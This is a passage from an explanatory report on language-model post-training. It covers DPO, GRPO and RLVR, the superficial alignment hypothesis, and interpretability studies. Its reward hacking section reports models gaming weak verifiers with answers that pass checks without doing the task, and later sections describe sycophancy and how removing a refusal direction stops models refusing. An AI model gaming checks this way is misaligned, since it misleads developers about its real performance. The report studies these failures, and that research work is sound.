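The contractors who judged the models had also supplied the training data, which might have biased the results. OpenAI got similar results when it used a second group of judges who had supplied none, and when it tested the models on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. The small InstructGPT was preferred to the large GPT-3 but scored lower on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion (56% to 79%), so the preference doesn't show that it was equally capable.

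Reinforcement learning also lowered scores on several public benchmarks. The table shows results for the largest models, prompted with worked examples. DROP and SQuAD test reading comprehension.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | With pretraining text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
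| French to English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

OpenAI trained the model in the last column by combining reinforcement learning with ordinary next-token prediction on GPT-3's pretraining text, using eight pretraining examples for every response the model wrote. This recovered most of the lost performance, and contractors liked the model about as much as before.

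OpenAI also tried simply strengthening the penalty on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, raising $\beta$ to 2, a hundred times its usual value. The reward fell sharply, and the reading scores never fully recovered. The scores probably stayed low because the penalty applies only to responses to the training prompts, so it does little to protect skills that those prompts don't use.

InstructGPT still had some faults after training. When a user asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it gave several possible reasons. OpenAI thinks this happened because the training set contained too few questions with false premises.

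### DPO

DPO uses the exact solution above to avoid training a separate reward model. Rearranging that solution gives the reward in terms of the probabilities:

$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{p^*(y)}{p_0(y)}+\beta\log Z$$

Nobody can compute $Z$ in practice, because it is a sum over every possible response. But the Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards, and $Z$ is the same for both responses to a request, so it cancels. Rafailov and colleagues put the model in training, $p$, in place of $p^*$ and obtained this loss:

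$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p(y_w\mid x)}{p_0(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{p(y_l\mid x)}{p_0(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Training uses a fixed set of preferred and rejected responses and a frozen copy of the starting model. It updates only the language model, which doesn't have to generate any text during training.

At the start, the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the formula gives the preferred response a 73% chance of winning when its probability has risen by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000, relative to the rejected one. That factor applies to the whole response, so if the preferred response has 200 tokens, making each of them about 5% likelier is enough.

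Pairs of answers that the model ranks more wrongly have more influence on the update. The model can degenerate without this weighting, as it did when Rafailov and colleagues tried a version that simply raised the probability of the preferred answer and lowered that of the other.

The loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected responses, so it can fall even while the preferred response becomes less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls further. The lost probability then goes to responses that nobody has compared. Lambert describes one remedy, which is to add the ordinary supervised loss on the preferred response. The pairs also stay the same as the model changes. They may even come from a different model, in which case training corrects mistakes that this model doesn't make. Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune the starting model on the preferred responses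 to reduce this mismatch.

The DPO paper tested the method on models with up to 6 billion parameters. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of comparisons. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, the win rates against human-written summaries were 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO.

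These results don't show that DPO is better than well-tuned reinforcement learning. In an experiment on writing positive film reviews, DPO outperformed even a version of PPO that had access to the true reward. Both methods optimise the same objective, so PPO did worse there because it optimised that objective less effectively. In the dialogue experiment, the researchers found no prompt or sampling setting with which a publicly available PPO model outperformed the small base model Pythia-2.8B. Lambert, who has used DPO in many open models, estimates that DPO achieves about 80% or more of the final performance.

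DPO made preference training much easier to copy. A team that couldn't keep four networks running stably could still use DPO to train on a public set of comparisons with a few lines of code.

### RLVR and GRPO

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program replaces the reward model. It compares final answers with known ones or runs tests on code, and usually gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Lambert traces the name to the Tülu 3 project in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 made the method popular in 2025.

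Many developers use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It needs no value model. Instead, the language model writes a group of $G$ responses to the same question, and GRPO compares each with the rest of its group. Response $i$, with reward $R_i$, gets an advantage of

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

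Suppose two out of eight responses are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage is 2.65, so a rare success counts for more than a common one. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Developers therefore need problems that the model can solve only some of the time, and the right set of problems changes as the model improves.

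The update raises the probability of every token in responses with a positive advantage and lowers it in the others. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) gives the objective as

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)A_i\big)$$

where $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in response $i$ and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the new probability of its token $t$ divided by the probability when the model wrote it. The clipping limits how far one batch can move the model. With $\epsilon=0.2$, a token in a good response earns nothing more once its probability has risen by 20%.

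GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, including tokens in any wrong steps on the way to a correct answer. It cannot identify which part of a long solution determined whether the answer was correct.

Some versions also subtract a KL penalty, as in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026). DeepSeek-R1 kept one, but many later recipes don't. In *Q&A 3*, Lambert agrees with the usual explanation for dropping it, that a reward model is only a stand-in for what people want, whereas a checked answer is actually right or wrong. When a team that included Lambert trained a model to operate a computer terminal, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but also lowered the reward, and the team left it out.

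Long reinforcement learning runs can be worthwhile. The Allen Institute ran one for about 28 days on 224 chips to train Olmo 3.1, and scores were still rising when the run ended. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $300,000, far less than pretraining the base model but a real expense for a small laboratory.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Lambert considers checked rewards much less prone to this than reward models, but a program may check only part of what the user wanted. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) sets up a simple case, a digit puzzle whose checker looks only at the last pair of digits in the answer. An answer with only that pair right earns the same reward as a fully correct one, so the reward doesn't favor the correct answer.

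Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found a similar problem in widely used models. They gave models descriptions of trains, some heading east and some west, and asked for a rule that explained the difference, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". Some models listed the eastbound trains by name instead. A checker that tests the answer only on the trains in the puzzle accepts such a list. To catch it, the researchers renamed all the trains and tested the same answer again, because a list of the old names no longer works after the renaming and a real rule does.

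The GPT-5 models and Olmo 3, which the researchers class as RLVR-trained, used this shortcut, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral never did. GPT-5-mini used it 0 times at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Across all models, 40 cases came from the ten easier levels and 458 from the ten harder ones. GPT-5 sometimes wrote its list in the form of a rule, which made the shortcut harder to spot.

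Those models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that RLVR was the cause. A controlled experiment by Helff and colleagues gives better evidence. They trained two copies of the same base model with Olmo 3's method and changed only the checker. The model trained with the weak checker began using the shortcut midway through training and relied on it more and more, while the one trained with the checker that renamed the trains hardly used it. The weak checker clearly caused the behaviour in this experiment, but the study covers only one kind of puzzle.

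The same thing can happen in training for instruction following. Developers often add conditions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required number of keywords, and reward the model for meeting them. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) trained five small models this way. The share of prompts on which the models met the conditions rose from 27% to 45% on average, but the quality of their answers, as judged by a language model, fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10. In all three pairs of Olmo 3 models they compared, the version after RLVR also met more conditions and gave worse answers than the version before it.

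In one extreme case, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's answer to a question scored 9.3 out of 10 for quality. When the researchers added that the response must include exactly five numbers, the model wrote only "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which passed the check but scored 2.

To solve this, Yoon and colleagues also checked how likely the response would be if the request came without the condition, since a response that ignores the question would then be unlikely. Simply rewarding likelihood didn't work, because the models learned to repeat predictable phrases. So the researchers gave a bonus only when the likelihood fell within a certain range, and no reward at all when it was higher. They set the range using the original model's responses with and without the condition. Quality then stayed at 4.6, but the models met the conditions on only 35% of prompts, so more than half of the apparent gain was lost.

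Researchers disagree about how much an imperfect checker matters. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes one account in which RLVR tolerates a checker that is wrong up to 20% of the time and any hacking comes from the base model, and another in which training amplifies even a trace of hacking. Both could be right about different kinds of error. Random mistakes reward no particular behaviour, so they should mostly average out over many responses. But if a checker always accepts the same trick, as in the train puzzles, the model can learn that trick.

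Anyone can download the code for GRPO, but good checkers are harder to copy, partly because the reward keeps rising during training even when the checker is bad. Developers see the problem only if they measure the model's answers in some other way.

### What a model learns from its own responses

Training a model on its own responses gives it feedback on its mistakes, which it doesn't get from copying examples that someone else wrote. Suppose a model often drops a minus sign. Correct demonstrations reduce this error only indirectly, by making the right tokens more likely. Reinforcement learning samples the model's own solutions and gives a low reward to those missing the sign, which makes them less likely. Lambert calls this a huge difference between the two methods.

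Training on its own attempts also gives the model practice at continuing text that contains its own mistakes, as it must when people use it. Polished demonstrations rarely contain mistakes, so they don't show how to recover from one. Attempts that recover from a mistake earn more reward than those that don't.

This kind of training can take account of what the model knows. In the case of the obscure doctor whose birth year is missing from the pretraining data, a demonstration teaches the model to state a year. In reinforcement learning, the model would guess various years, nearly all of them wrong, and a reward that scores "I don't know" above a wrong answer would teach it to say that it doesn't know. But if both earn zero, as with a simple checker, the training doesn't discourage guessing.

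InstructGPT provides some evidence of this benefit. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, GPT-3 gave truthful and informative answers to 25% of ordinary questions, compared with 27% after supervised fine-tuning and 69% for InstructGPT. These are automatic scores, which OpenAI's researchers acknowledge overstated the improvement, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

The gains don't always require new data. *DeepSeekMath* reports that reinforcement learning substantially improved a fine-tuned model using only data from its supervised fine-tuning.

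Training on its own responses may also help a model keep its other skills. Lambert describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to navigate streets using directions such as "north" and then tested it with "left" and "right". Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy on this test from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning reduced it to 1.3%. In another study he cites, models forgot more when training changed their output probabilities more, and reinforcement learning tended to find solutions that changed them less. This advantage came entirely from using the model's own responses. Making bad responses less likely had no noticeable effect on forgetting.

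InstructGPT is an exception. Its scores on SQuAD and French translation fell much further in reinforcement learning than in supervised fine-tuning, until OpenAI mixed in pretraining text. So training a model on its own responses doesn't guarantee that it will keep its skills, at least when a reward model scores those responses.

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the model already does some of the time. In the exact solution, a response that starts with zero probability stays at zero, and in GRPO, the model learns nothing from a question it never answers correctly. A demonstration, however, can show the model a solution it would never have found. On-policy distillation partly combines the two methods, because a stronger teacher corrects the student's own text token by token. Without such a teacher or good demonstrations, a rival needs a base model that already succeeds now and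 then, and this part of an instruct model's quality still depends on pretraining.

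## How deep the change goes: word choice and inner workings

A base model needs very little training to start answering requests. Some researchers conclude from this that instruction tuning adds hardly any knowledge or skill, and mainly changes how the model presents what it learned in pretraining. If they are right, a rival with a good base model already has most of what it needs to build a good assistant.

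### LIMA and the superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2023) named this idea the superficial alignment hypothesis. "Alignment" here means training a model to respond as users want, which includes instruct training. On this view, alignment only teaches a model which of the formats it saw in pretraining to use with people, so a small set of examples should be enough.

Zhou and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning LLaMA, a 65-billion-parameter base model from Meta, on 1,000 examples, without reinforcement learning. Most of the examples came from websites: 400 answers from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, 200 how-to articles from wikiHow and 150 pieces of creative writing from Reddit. They wrote 200 more themselves and took the last 50 from a collection of academic tasks. The requests varied widely, but the responses all had the tone of a helpful assistant.

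Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other models from April 2023. They judged LIMA's answer equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Google Bard's in 58%, and DaVinci003's in 65%, although OpenAI had trained DaVinci003 with human feedback. They also tended to prefer LIMA to the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples from another dataset.

These figures count ties as wins for LIMA, so GPT-4 gave the better answer 57% of the time. When Zhou and colleagues checked 50 of LIMA's answers themselves, six did not meet the prompt's requirements. LIMA also responded unsafely to four of ten malicious requests.

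The quality of the examples also mattered. A smaller LLaMA model trained on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers scored half a point higher, on a six-point scale, than one trained on 2,000 unfiltered answers. The experiment shows that a small set of carefully chosen examples can turn a strong base model into a decent assistant, but not what the examples changed in the model, because even a small dataset could cause a large change.

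### Comparing the models token by token

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) compared a base model and an instruct model token by token. They had the instruct model answer a request, always choosing its most likely token. Then, for each position in the answer, they gave the base model the request and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the token the instruct model had chosen.

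Llama-2-7B and its chat version had the same first-choice token at 77.7% of positions, averaged over 1,000 requests. The chat version's token was among the base model's top three at 92.2% of positions. Lin and colleagues call the remaining positions "shifted". Their summary of the work, *Alignment as Token Distribution Shifts* (2023), puts the shifted share at 5% to 8% across the models they compared.

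The shifted tokens were mostly words of style or caution, such as "Thank", "However", "Here", "sorry" and "cannot", and they were most common near the start of an answer. Tokens that stated facts seldom shifted. In one answer about a dog breed, the base model's first choices included "Chihuahua" and most of the details of the breed's size.

If instruction tuning mostly changes style, a prompt might have the same effect. Lin and colleagues wrote one, called URIAL, with general instructions and three example answers in the style of an assistant, about 1,000 tokens long. Language models rated the prompted models' answers from 1 to 5 for qualities such as helpfulness and safety. The prompt raised Llama-2-70B's average from 3.33 to 4.74, slightly above the 4.67 of Meta's chat version. With the prompt, the weaker Llama-2-7B averaged 4.33, below its chat version's 4.47. Lin and colleagues cautioned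 that coding, mathematics and work as an agent might still require training.

### How much a few tokens can change

This comparison makes the two models look more alike than they are in use. At position 150, the base model has read 149 tokens of a good answer, which it might never have written itself. When each model writes its own answer, the texts diverge at the first token where the models' choices differ. If their top choices differ at 22.3% of positions, and those positions are spread evenly, this happens after four or five tokens on average. It would usually happen sooner, because the differences cluster at the start.

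The share of shifted positions is therefore a poor measure of how much the whole answer changes. In a 200-token answer, 7% is 14 tokens. If the first of them changes from "Sure" to "I can't", the rest of the answer becomes a refusal. Yet most of the refusal's tokens would still count as unshifted, because a base model would also continue "I can't" with a refusal.

In a two-week project on the small model Gemma 2 2B, Jacob and Santiago measured how much one word choice contributed to a refusal. While refusing an inappropriate request, the instruct model wrote "you" where the base model gave a quotation mark a probability of 0.99. When the researchers let the base model continue from the quotation mark, it translated the offending phrase 92% of the time, compared with 71% when it continued from "you". So that token made a difference, but the refusal also depended on others.

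The Qwen Pilot Team (2026) ran a more thorough test on models trained to reason. *Sparse but Critical* compares the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. On competition mathematics, the probabilities for the next token barely changed at more than 83% of positions for one version and more than 98% for the other. The team then swapped tokens between the models. Taking a small fraction of tokens from the trained model while the base model wrote a solution raised accuracy to the trained model's level. Inserting a similarly small number of the base model's tokens into the trained model's solutions lowered accuracy to the base model's level.

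*On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) also recovered the trained model's accuracy by replacing a few tokens. Choosing tokens by how much training had raised or lowered their probability took the fewest replacements, fewer than choosing them by the overall difference between the two models.

These swaps support one half of the hypothesis. Training mostly moved probability among tokens that were already likely under the base model, so the base model could have produced the better tokens itself. But changing a few positions was enough to produce the whole gain in accuracy, so the rarity of the change is a poor reason to call it superficial. The result doesn't apply to all post-training, since supervised fine-tuning changed many more positions in the same base model. A rival couldn't use these swaps to avoid the training, because the replacement tokens came from the trained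 model.

### What prompts and small datasets leave out

In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested Lin and colleagues' prompt on more base models. They used MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 scores a model's answers to a question and a follow-up, each out of ten.

| Model | First answer, prompted base | First answer, instruct | Follow-up, prompted base | Follow-up, instruct |
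|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

The prompted base model gave the better first answer only for the two models at the top, both of which Lin and colleagues had used. From Llama 2 to Llama 3, the 70-billion-parameter instruct model improved by about 1.6 points on first answers, while the prompted base model improved by 0.1. This suggests that much of the visible progress came from better post-training, although a single fixed prompt may not show the best a newer base model can do.

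The follow-up scores somewhat understate how well prompting works, because the examples in the prompt contained no follow-up questions. Adding some raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 5.31 to 6.44, still well below its instruct version's score. For first answers, searching for and adding three more good examples raised the same model's score to 7.81, closing about two-thirds of the gap with the instruct version.

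Part of prompting's success also comes from the settings for choosing tokens. With the prompt's usual settings, which discourage repetition and always take the most likely token, Mistral-7B v0.2 scored 6.61 without examples and 7.00 with them. Hewitt and colleagues' hand-written rules also relied on a repetition penalty. The instruct model did well under almost any settings, so one benefit of training is reliability when the software samples less likely tokens.

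Another objection is that some skills keep improving with more training data. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned base models on growing sets of examples for mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step questions. Accuracy rose roughly as a power of the number of examples. Formatting errors mostly stopped falling after 100 examples, but reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling as they added thousands.

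They also trained Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and, separately, on 1,000 mathematics problems. The LIMA version got 14.7% of grade-school problems right, and the mathematics version got 46.5%. Yet when asked which response was better, GPT-4o chose the LIMA version's 84.4% of the time and the mathematics version's 0.24%. Preferences that so strongly favor chatty wrong answers are poor evidence of ability. This weakens the original case for the hypothesis, which rested on preferences, although the LIMA study's main judges were people.

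Raghavendra and colleagues also argue that post-training helps a model take in new facts and use them. They tested this with questions about 100 news events that happened after the base model's pretraining. Before being taught the events, a version trained on multi-step questions already answered 32% of the direct questions correctly, compared with 8% for the base model, so some of its advantage probably came from better guessing or from answering in the expected form.

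The steady gains in reasoning are harder to dismiss as superficial, but accuracy alone doesn't show where the ability came from. Training on thousands of worked problems may teach a model new methods, or it may make the model use methods from pretraining more consistently. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) nevertheless suggests that reasoning may be less superficial than the earlier findings about style indicated.

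### Measuring how much information training must add

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, blame part of this dispute on vague words such as "knowledge" and "capabilities". They replace them with a quantity, the length of the shortest program that makes a given model perform a task well enough:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta)=\min_P\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

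Here $T$ is the task, $\delta$ is the target score, $\theta$ is the model's parameters and $P_\theta$ is a program that can use them. The program might contain a prompt, some examples to fine-tune the model on, or a set of extra parameters. Its length measures how much information somebody has to add to the model. The hypothesis is then that a pretrained model makes this length small for many difficult tasks.

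Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program exactly, so the researchers looked for short programs that worked. On grade-school mathematics, their three base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% unaided. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the score of the largest model, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%. On instructions with checkable conditions, programs of a little over 1.25 megabytes were enough for each model's best score. The researchers used base models from before midtraining, the stage when developers add questions and answers to the training data, so the small programs weren't just recovering that material.

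The base Olmo 3 7B model needed a program of about 625 kilobytes to reach its best mathematics score. After post-training, a program longer than about 1.25 kilobytes hardly helped, because the model already did well without it. This fits the idea that post-training makes existing abilities easier to use.

But post-training also raised the best score any of their programs could reach. For the small model SmolLM3, that score rose from 58.4% to 82.8% in mathematics and from 49.6% to 70.5% in instruction following. The model's developers had included training examples for both tests in post-training, which may explain part of the gain. The researchers reply to Raghavendra and colleagues that high scores may indeed need far more information, which is why their definition includes the target score. The two papers therefore mostly agree on the facts.

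This measure counts the length of the finished program but not the work of finding it, which is an important omission for a rival. A 545-byte prompt takes no effort to copy but may take many trials to discover, and the researchers searched over many settings for each method. A recipe could likewise add little information to a model and still be expensive to develop.

### Changes in the network's components

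A language model passes text through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In each layer, every token has an internal state, a long list of numbers called activations. Attention heads bring information from earlier tokens into that state, and a feed-forward network then transforms each token's state separately. Researchers can compare these parts in a base model and its instruct version.

*From Language Modeling to Instruction Following* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) used gradients to estimate how strongly each word of a prompt affects each word of the response. After instruction tuning, the words that stated the instruction influenced the response more steadily throughout. Attention heads captured more relationships between instruction verbs and other words, and the training redirected the feed-forward networks' pretrained knowledge towards tasks that users ask for.

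Researchers disagree about which layers matter most. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) cites Wu and colleagues as finding that the changes concentrate in the lower and middle layers. In its review of earlier work, *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) points to the final layers as the ones that make a model follow instructions. Both may be right, since a change in an early layer can alter what a later one does.

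In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) asked whether instruct training creates new concepts or uses old ones differently. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to rebuild a model's activations from a small number of active "features" at a time. Many features match a recognisable concept, such as Python programming. They trained autoencoders on six base models and used them to rebuild the activations of the instruct versions. The results were only 7% to 9% worse. When the two models' activations differed on the same text, different features of the same autoencoder tended to be active. They call this feature drift, meaning that the concepts remain but the model uses them in new situations.

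However, an autoencoder trained only on a base model can't reveal a wholly new feature, because anything new would appear as error. Galichin and colleagues used base-model features to study refusal. Earlier work had found that a single direction in a model's activations controls refusal, so that removing it stops a model from refusing. They rebuilt this direction in Gemma 2 2B from the 64 base-model features that became most active when the instruct model read harmful requests. Removing the rebuilt direction cut the share of safe responses from 100% to about 10%, and adding it made the model refuse about half of harmless requests. Features chosen in the same way from the base model's activations worked much worse, and only five of those 64 were also in the first set.

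So the ingredients of refusal existed before training, and training combined them. Yet the rebuilt direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.51 to the real one, where 1 is a perfect match. The features therefore account for about a quarter of the direction (0.51 squared is 0.26). The rest may be new, or it may come from existing features that the method missed. Galichin and colleagues acknowledge that other studies, which trained autoencoders on both models together, found features for tool use and apologies specific to the instruct model.

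Training can also suppress behavior the base model already had. Jacob and Santiago trained an autoencoder on the differences between the activations of a base model and its instruct version. They then joined the lower half of the base model to the upper half of the instruct model. After the words "I'm here to help with any questions", this hybrid continued with "or concerns" 42% of the time. Adding one of the features that distinguished the two models reduced this to 2%.

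### The same heads with different strengths

Pandere and colleagues studied what happens when a prompt contradicts a fact the model learned in pretraining. Their prompts stated, for example, that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. The model can answer from the prompt or from memory, and earlier work had traced this choice to a small set of attention heads. The researchers asked whether instruction tuning "rewires" the model, so that different heads determine the answer, or "gates" it, so that the same heads have more or less influence.

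The study compared three pairs of base and instruct models with three to four billion parameters. The table shows how often each model followed the false statement.

| Model | Short statement, base | Short statement, instruct | Detailed passage, base | Detailed passage, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100% | 87.8% |
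| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

The instruct models rejected a bare false statement far more often, but adding a few sentences of made-up detail about Messi's basketball career removed most of that resistance.

To find the heads responsible, the researchers estimated how much a small change in each head's output would shift the model between the two answers. In each pair, eight or nine of the ten most influential heads were the same before and after training. As a check, the researchers switched off five heads that favoured the prompt, and the base models followed it much less. Switching off randomly chosen heads made almost no difference.

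The connections between heads changed more than the heads themselves. Of the 50 most important connections, Llama kept 38, Gemma 35 and Qwen 28. Pandere and colleagues had decided in advance to count connections as rewired only if their overlap fell below 0.3 on a scale where 1 means identical, and Qwen's was 0.39. They conclude that training gates the circuit rather than rewiring it. This seems right for the heads, but "the same circuit" overstates the similarity in Qwen, where nearly half of the most important connections are different.

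### Why instruct models give in to a user's opinion

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct multiple-choice science questions that it could answer, then added a wrong opinion such as "I believe the answer is (B)". On 32.8% of these questions, at least one wrong opinion changed the model's answer.

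The researchers used a method called patching. They ran the model on a question with and without the opinion and recorded the activations. Then they repeated the run with the opinion but replaced one head's output with its output from the run without the opinion. If the original answer became more likely again, that head had helped change it. A score of 0 means the replacement had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the preference for the original answer.

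Some attention heads in the earlier layers carry the user's opinion to the position where the model is about to answer. Others, from layer 17 onwards, retrieve the answer, and the opinion steers them towards the wrong one. In the cases where the model had agreed with the user, replacing the outputs of just four of the heads that carry the opinion reduced that agreement from 100% to 13.5%.

The opinion heads and retrieval heads already exist in the base model. Seven of the ten strongest opinion heads and nine of the ten strongest retrieval heads are the same in the base and instruct models. But the average effect of the ten strongest opinion heads more than doubled, from 0.051 to 0.116, while that of the retrieval heads barely changed, from 0.117 to 0.118. The opinion heads are the clearest example of instruction tuning amplifying something that pretraining had produced.

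The doubling probably overstates the general increase, because the researchers selected the heads that were strongest in the instruct model. Across all early heads, effects were about a third larger in the instruct model than in the base model. The instruct model also had its chat template, which the base model lacked, so training may not account for the whole difference.

The result also does not show that instruct models give in more often, because the researchers analysed only questions on which a model had changed its answer. Pandere and colleagues found that instruct models resist short false statements better. When the user merely asked "Are you sure?", mostly different heads were involved, and several of them appeared to suppress the correct answer without promoting any particular wrong one. Weakening the opinion heads might therefore leave this kind of sycophancy in place.

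### What the chat template switches on

Some of the change appears only when the input contains chat markers. In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) asked eight pairs of models questions about themselves, such as "What does it feel like to be you?", and ran each instruct model with and without its chat template. A language model then checked the answers for disclaimers, such as "I'm just an AI", and for claims of experience, such as "I feel".

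| Model and input | Disclaimers | Claims of experience |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, plain text | 12% | 5.5% |
| Instruct model, plain text | 36% | 15% |
| Instruct model, chat template | 53% | 1% |

The change in parameters raised the rate of disclaimers by 24 percentage points, and the template added another 17. Without the template, however, claims of experience were nearly three times as common in the instruct models as in the base models. Adding the template almost eliminated these claims, making them rarer than in the base models.

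In three of the models, Maczan also subtracted the average activations without a disclaimer from those with one. Adding this difference to an instruct model running without its template brought disclaimers up to the usual level or higher. As a control, he added a random change of the same size. It had little effect in Llama and Gemma, as expected, but it reduced disclaimers by 25 points in Qwen for reasons he couldn't explain, so the evidence for Qwen is weaker.

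### When a model's answers don't match its activations

Training can also change whether a model uses information it already has. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts came from a person or an AI. He also trained probes, simple classifiers that predict the answer from a model's activations. The probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not, often ranking human texts as more AI-like than the AI texts.

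Post-training made this worse on average, lowering $d'$ by 0.34 in Laubrock's measurements. This measure is the distance, in standard deviations, between a judge's average evidence for the two kinds of text. It is zero when the judge is guessing and negative when the judge ranks them backwards.

Post-training helped on another task, in which Laubrock asked models whether statements were true, including negated ones such as "Paris is not in France". Probes could distinguish true statements from false ones almost perfectly using any model's activations, yet several base models answered badly, and post-training fixed their answers. In both tasks, post-training mainly changed how the model turned its activations into an answer, although it also somewhat changed how the model represented negated statements.

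Laubrock located the change in authorship judgements in two models by joining the lower layers from one training stage to the upper layers from another. The change happened during supervised fine-tuning and depended on parameters in the early layers. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that training only adjusts the last step before the output.

He then tried to correct the judgements by adding 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to the fine-tuning data. The model improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but its answers on chat messages became reversed. A probe trained on news texts in the base model made the same mistake. This is probably because a clue that marks AI writing in newspapers points the other way in casual chat. The examples taught the model to use information it already had, but not to recognise when that information was misleading.

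### Where "amplifies what was there" stops being enough

In its loosest form, the idea that training amplifies behaviour already present in the base model can't be wrong, because a base model gives every possible text some probability, however tiny. The idea is useful only if we specify what was there and how much had to change.

This explanation works well for the style of single answers and for the attention heads behind sycophancy and conflicts of fact. It explains less about long conversations and mathematics, where more training keeps bringing large gains, and it does not account for most of the refusal direction. It also misses cases where training suppresses a behaviour or makes the model misuse its own information. Most of the studies of inner workings used models with at most nine billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the largest models and their longer post-training.

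Even where the idea holds, it doesn't make an instruct model easy to copy. A base model has tendencies both to correct its users and to flatter them. A rival with the same base model would still have to work out which tendencies to strengthen, by how much and in which situations, and then find training data that does this without making the model worse in other ways.

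## What improves and what gets worse in behaviour

The base and instruct versions of a model share the same pretraining, so differences in their behaviour should show what post-training adds and removes. The comparison is difficult because the two versions need different prompts, and a prompt that suits one can make the other perform worse.

### Better scores and steadier beliefs

The clearest gains in ability are in small models. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) compared eight base models with their instruct versions. On Math-500, a set of 500 advanced problems, the instruct version of Llama-3 3B solved 67.2% and the base version 29.0%. The instruct version of Kimi-K2, which has a trillion parameters, solved 94.2% and the base version 93.8%, but the base version's score was so high that it left little room for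 a gain.

Models that improve at mathematics don't necessarily improve at other tasks. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* covers more than 20 open models trained for reasoning, and most of those that did well in mathematics failed to transfer their gains to areas such as coding, planning and scientific questions.

Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, tested how well language models reproduce population statistics, such as the share of 16-year-olds in the United States who have ever used marijuana. A score of 100 means the model's figures are statistically indistinguishable from the survey data, and 0 means they are no better than a blind guess. The researchers compared five base models with their instruct versions on 94 tasks, each about how a rate varies with two to five traits such as age, sex and income. Every instruct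 model scored at least as high on average as its base model. Scores rose from zero on a number of tasks and fell on a few.

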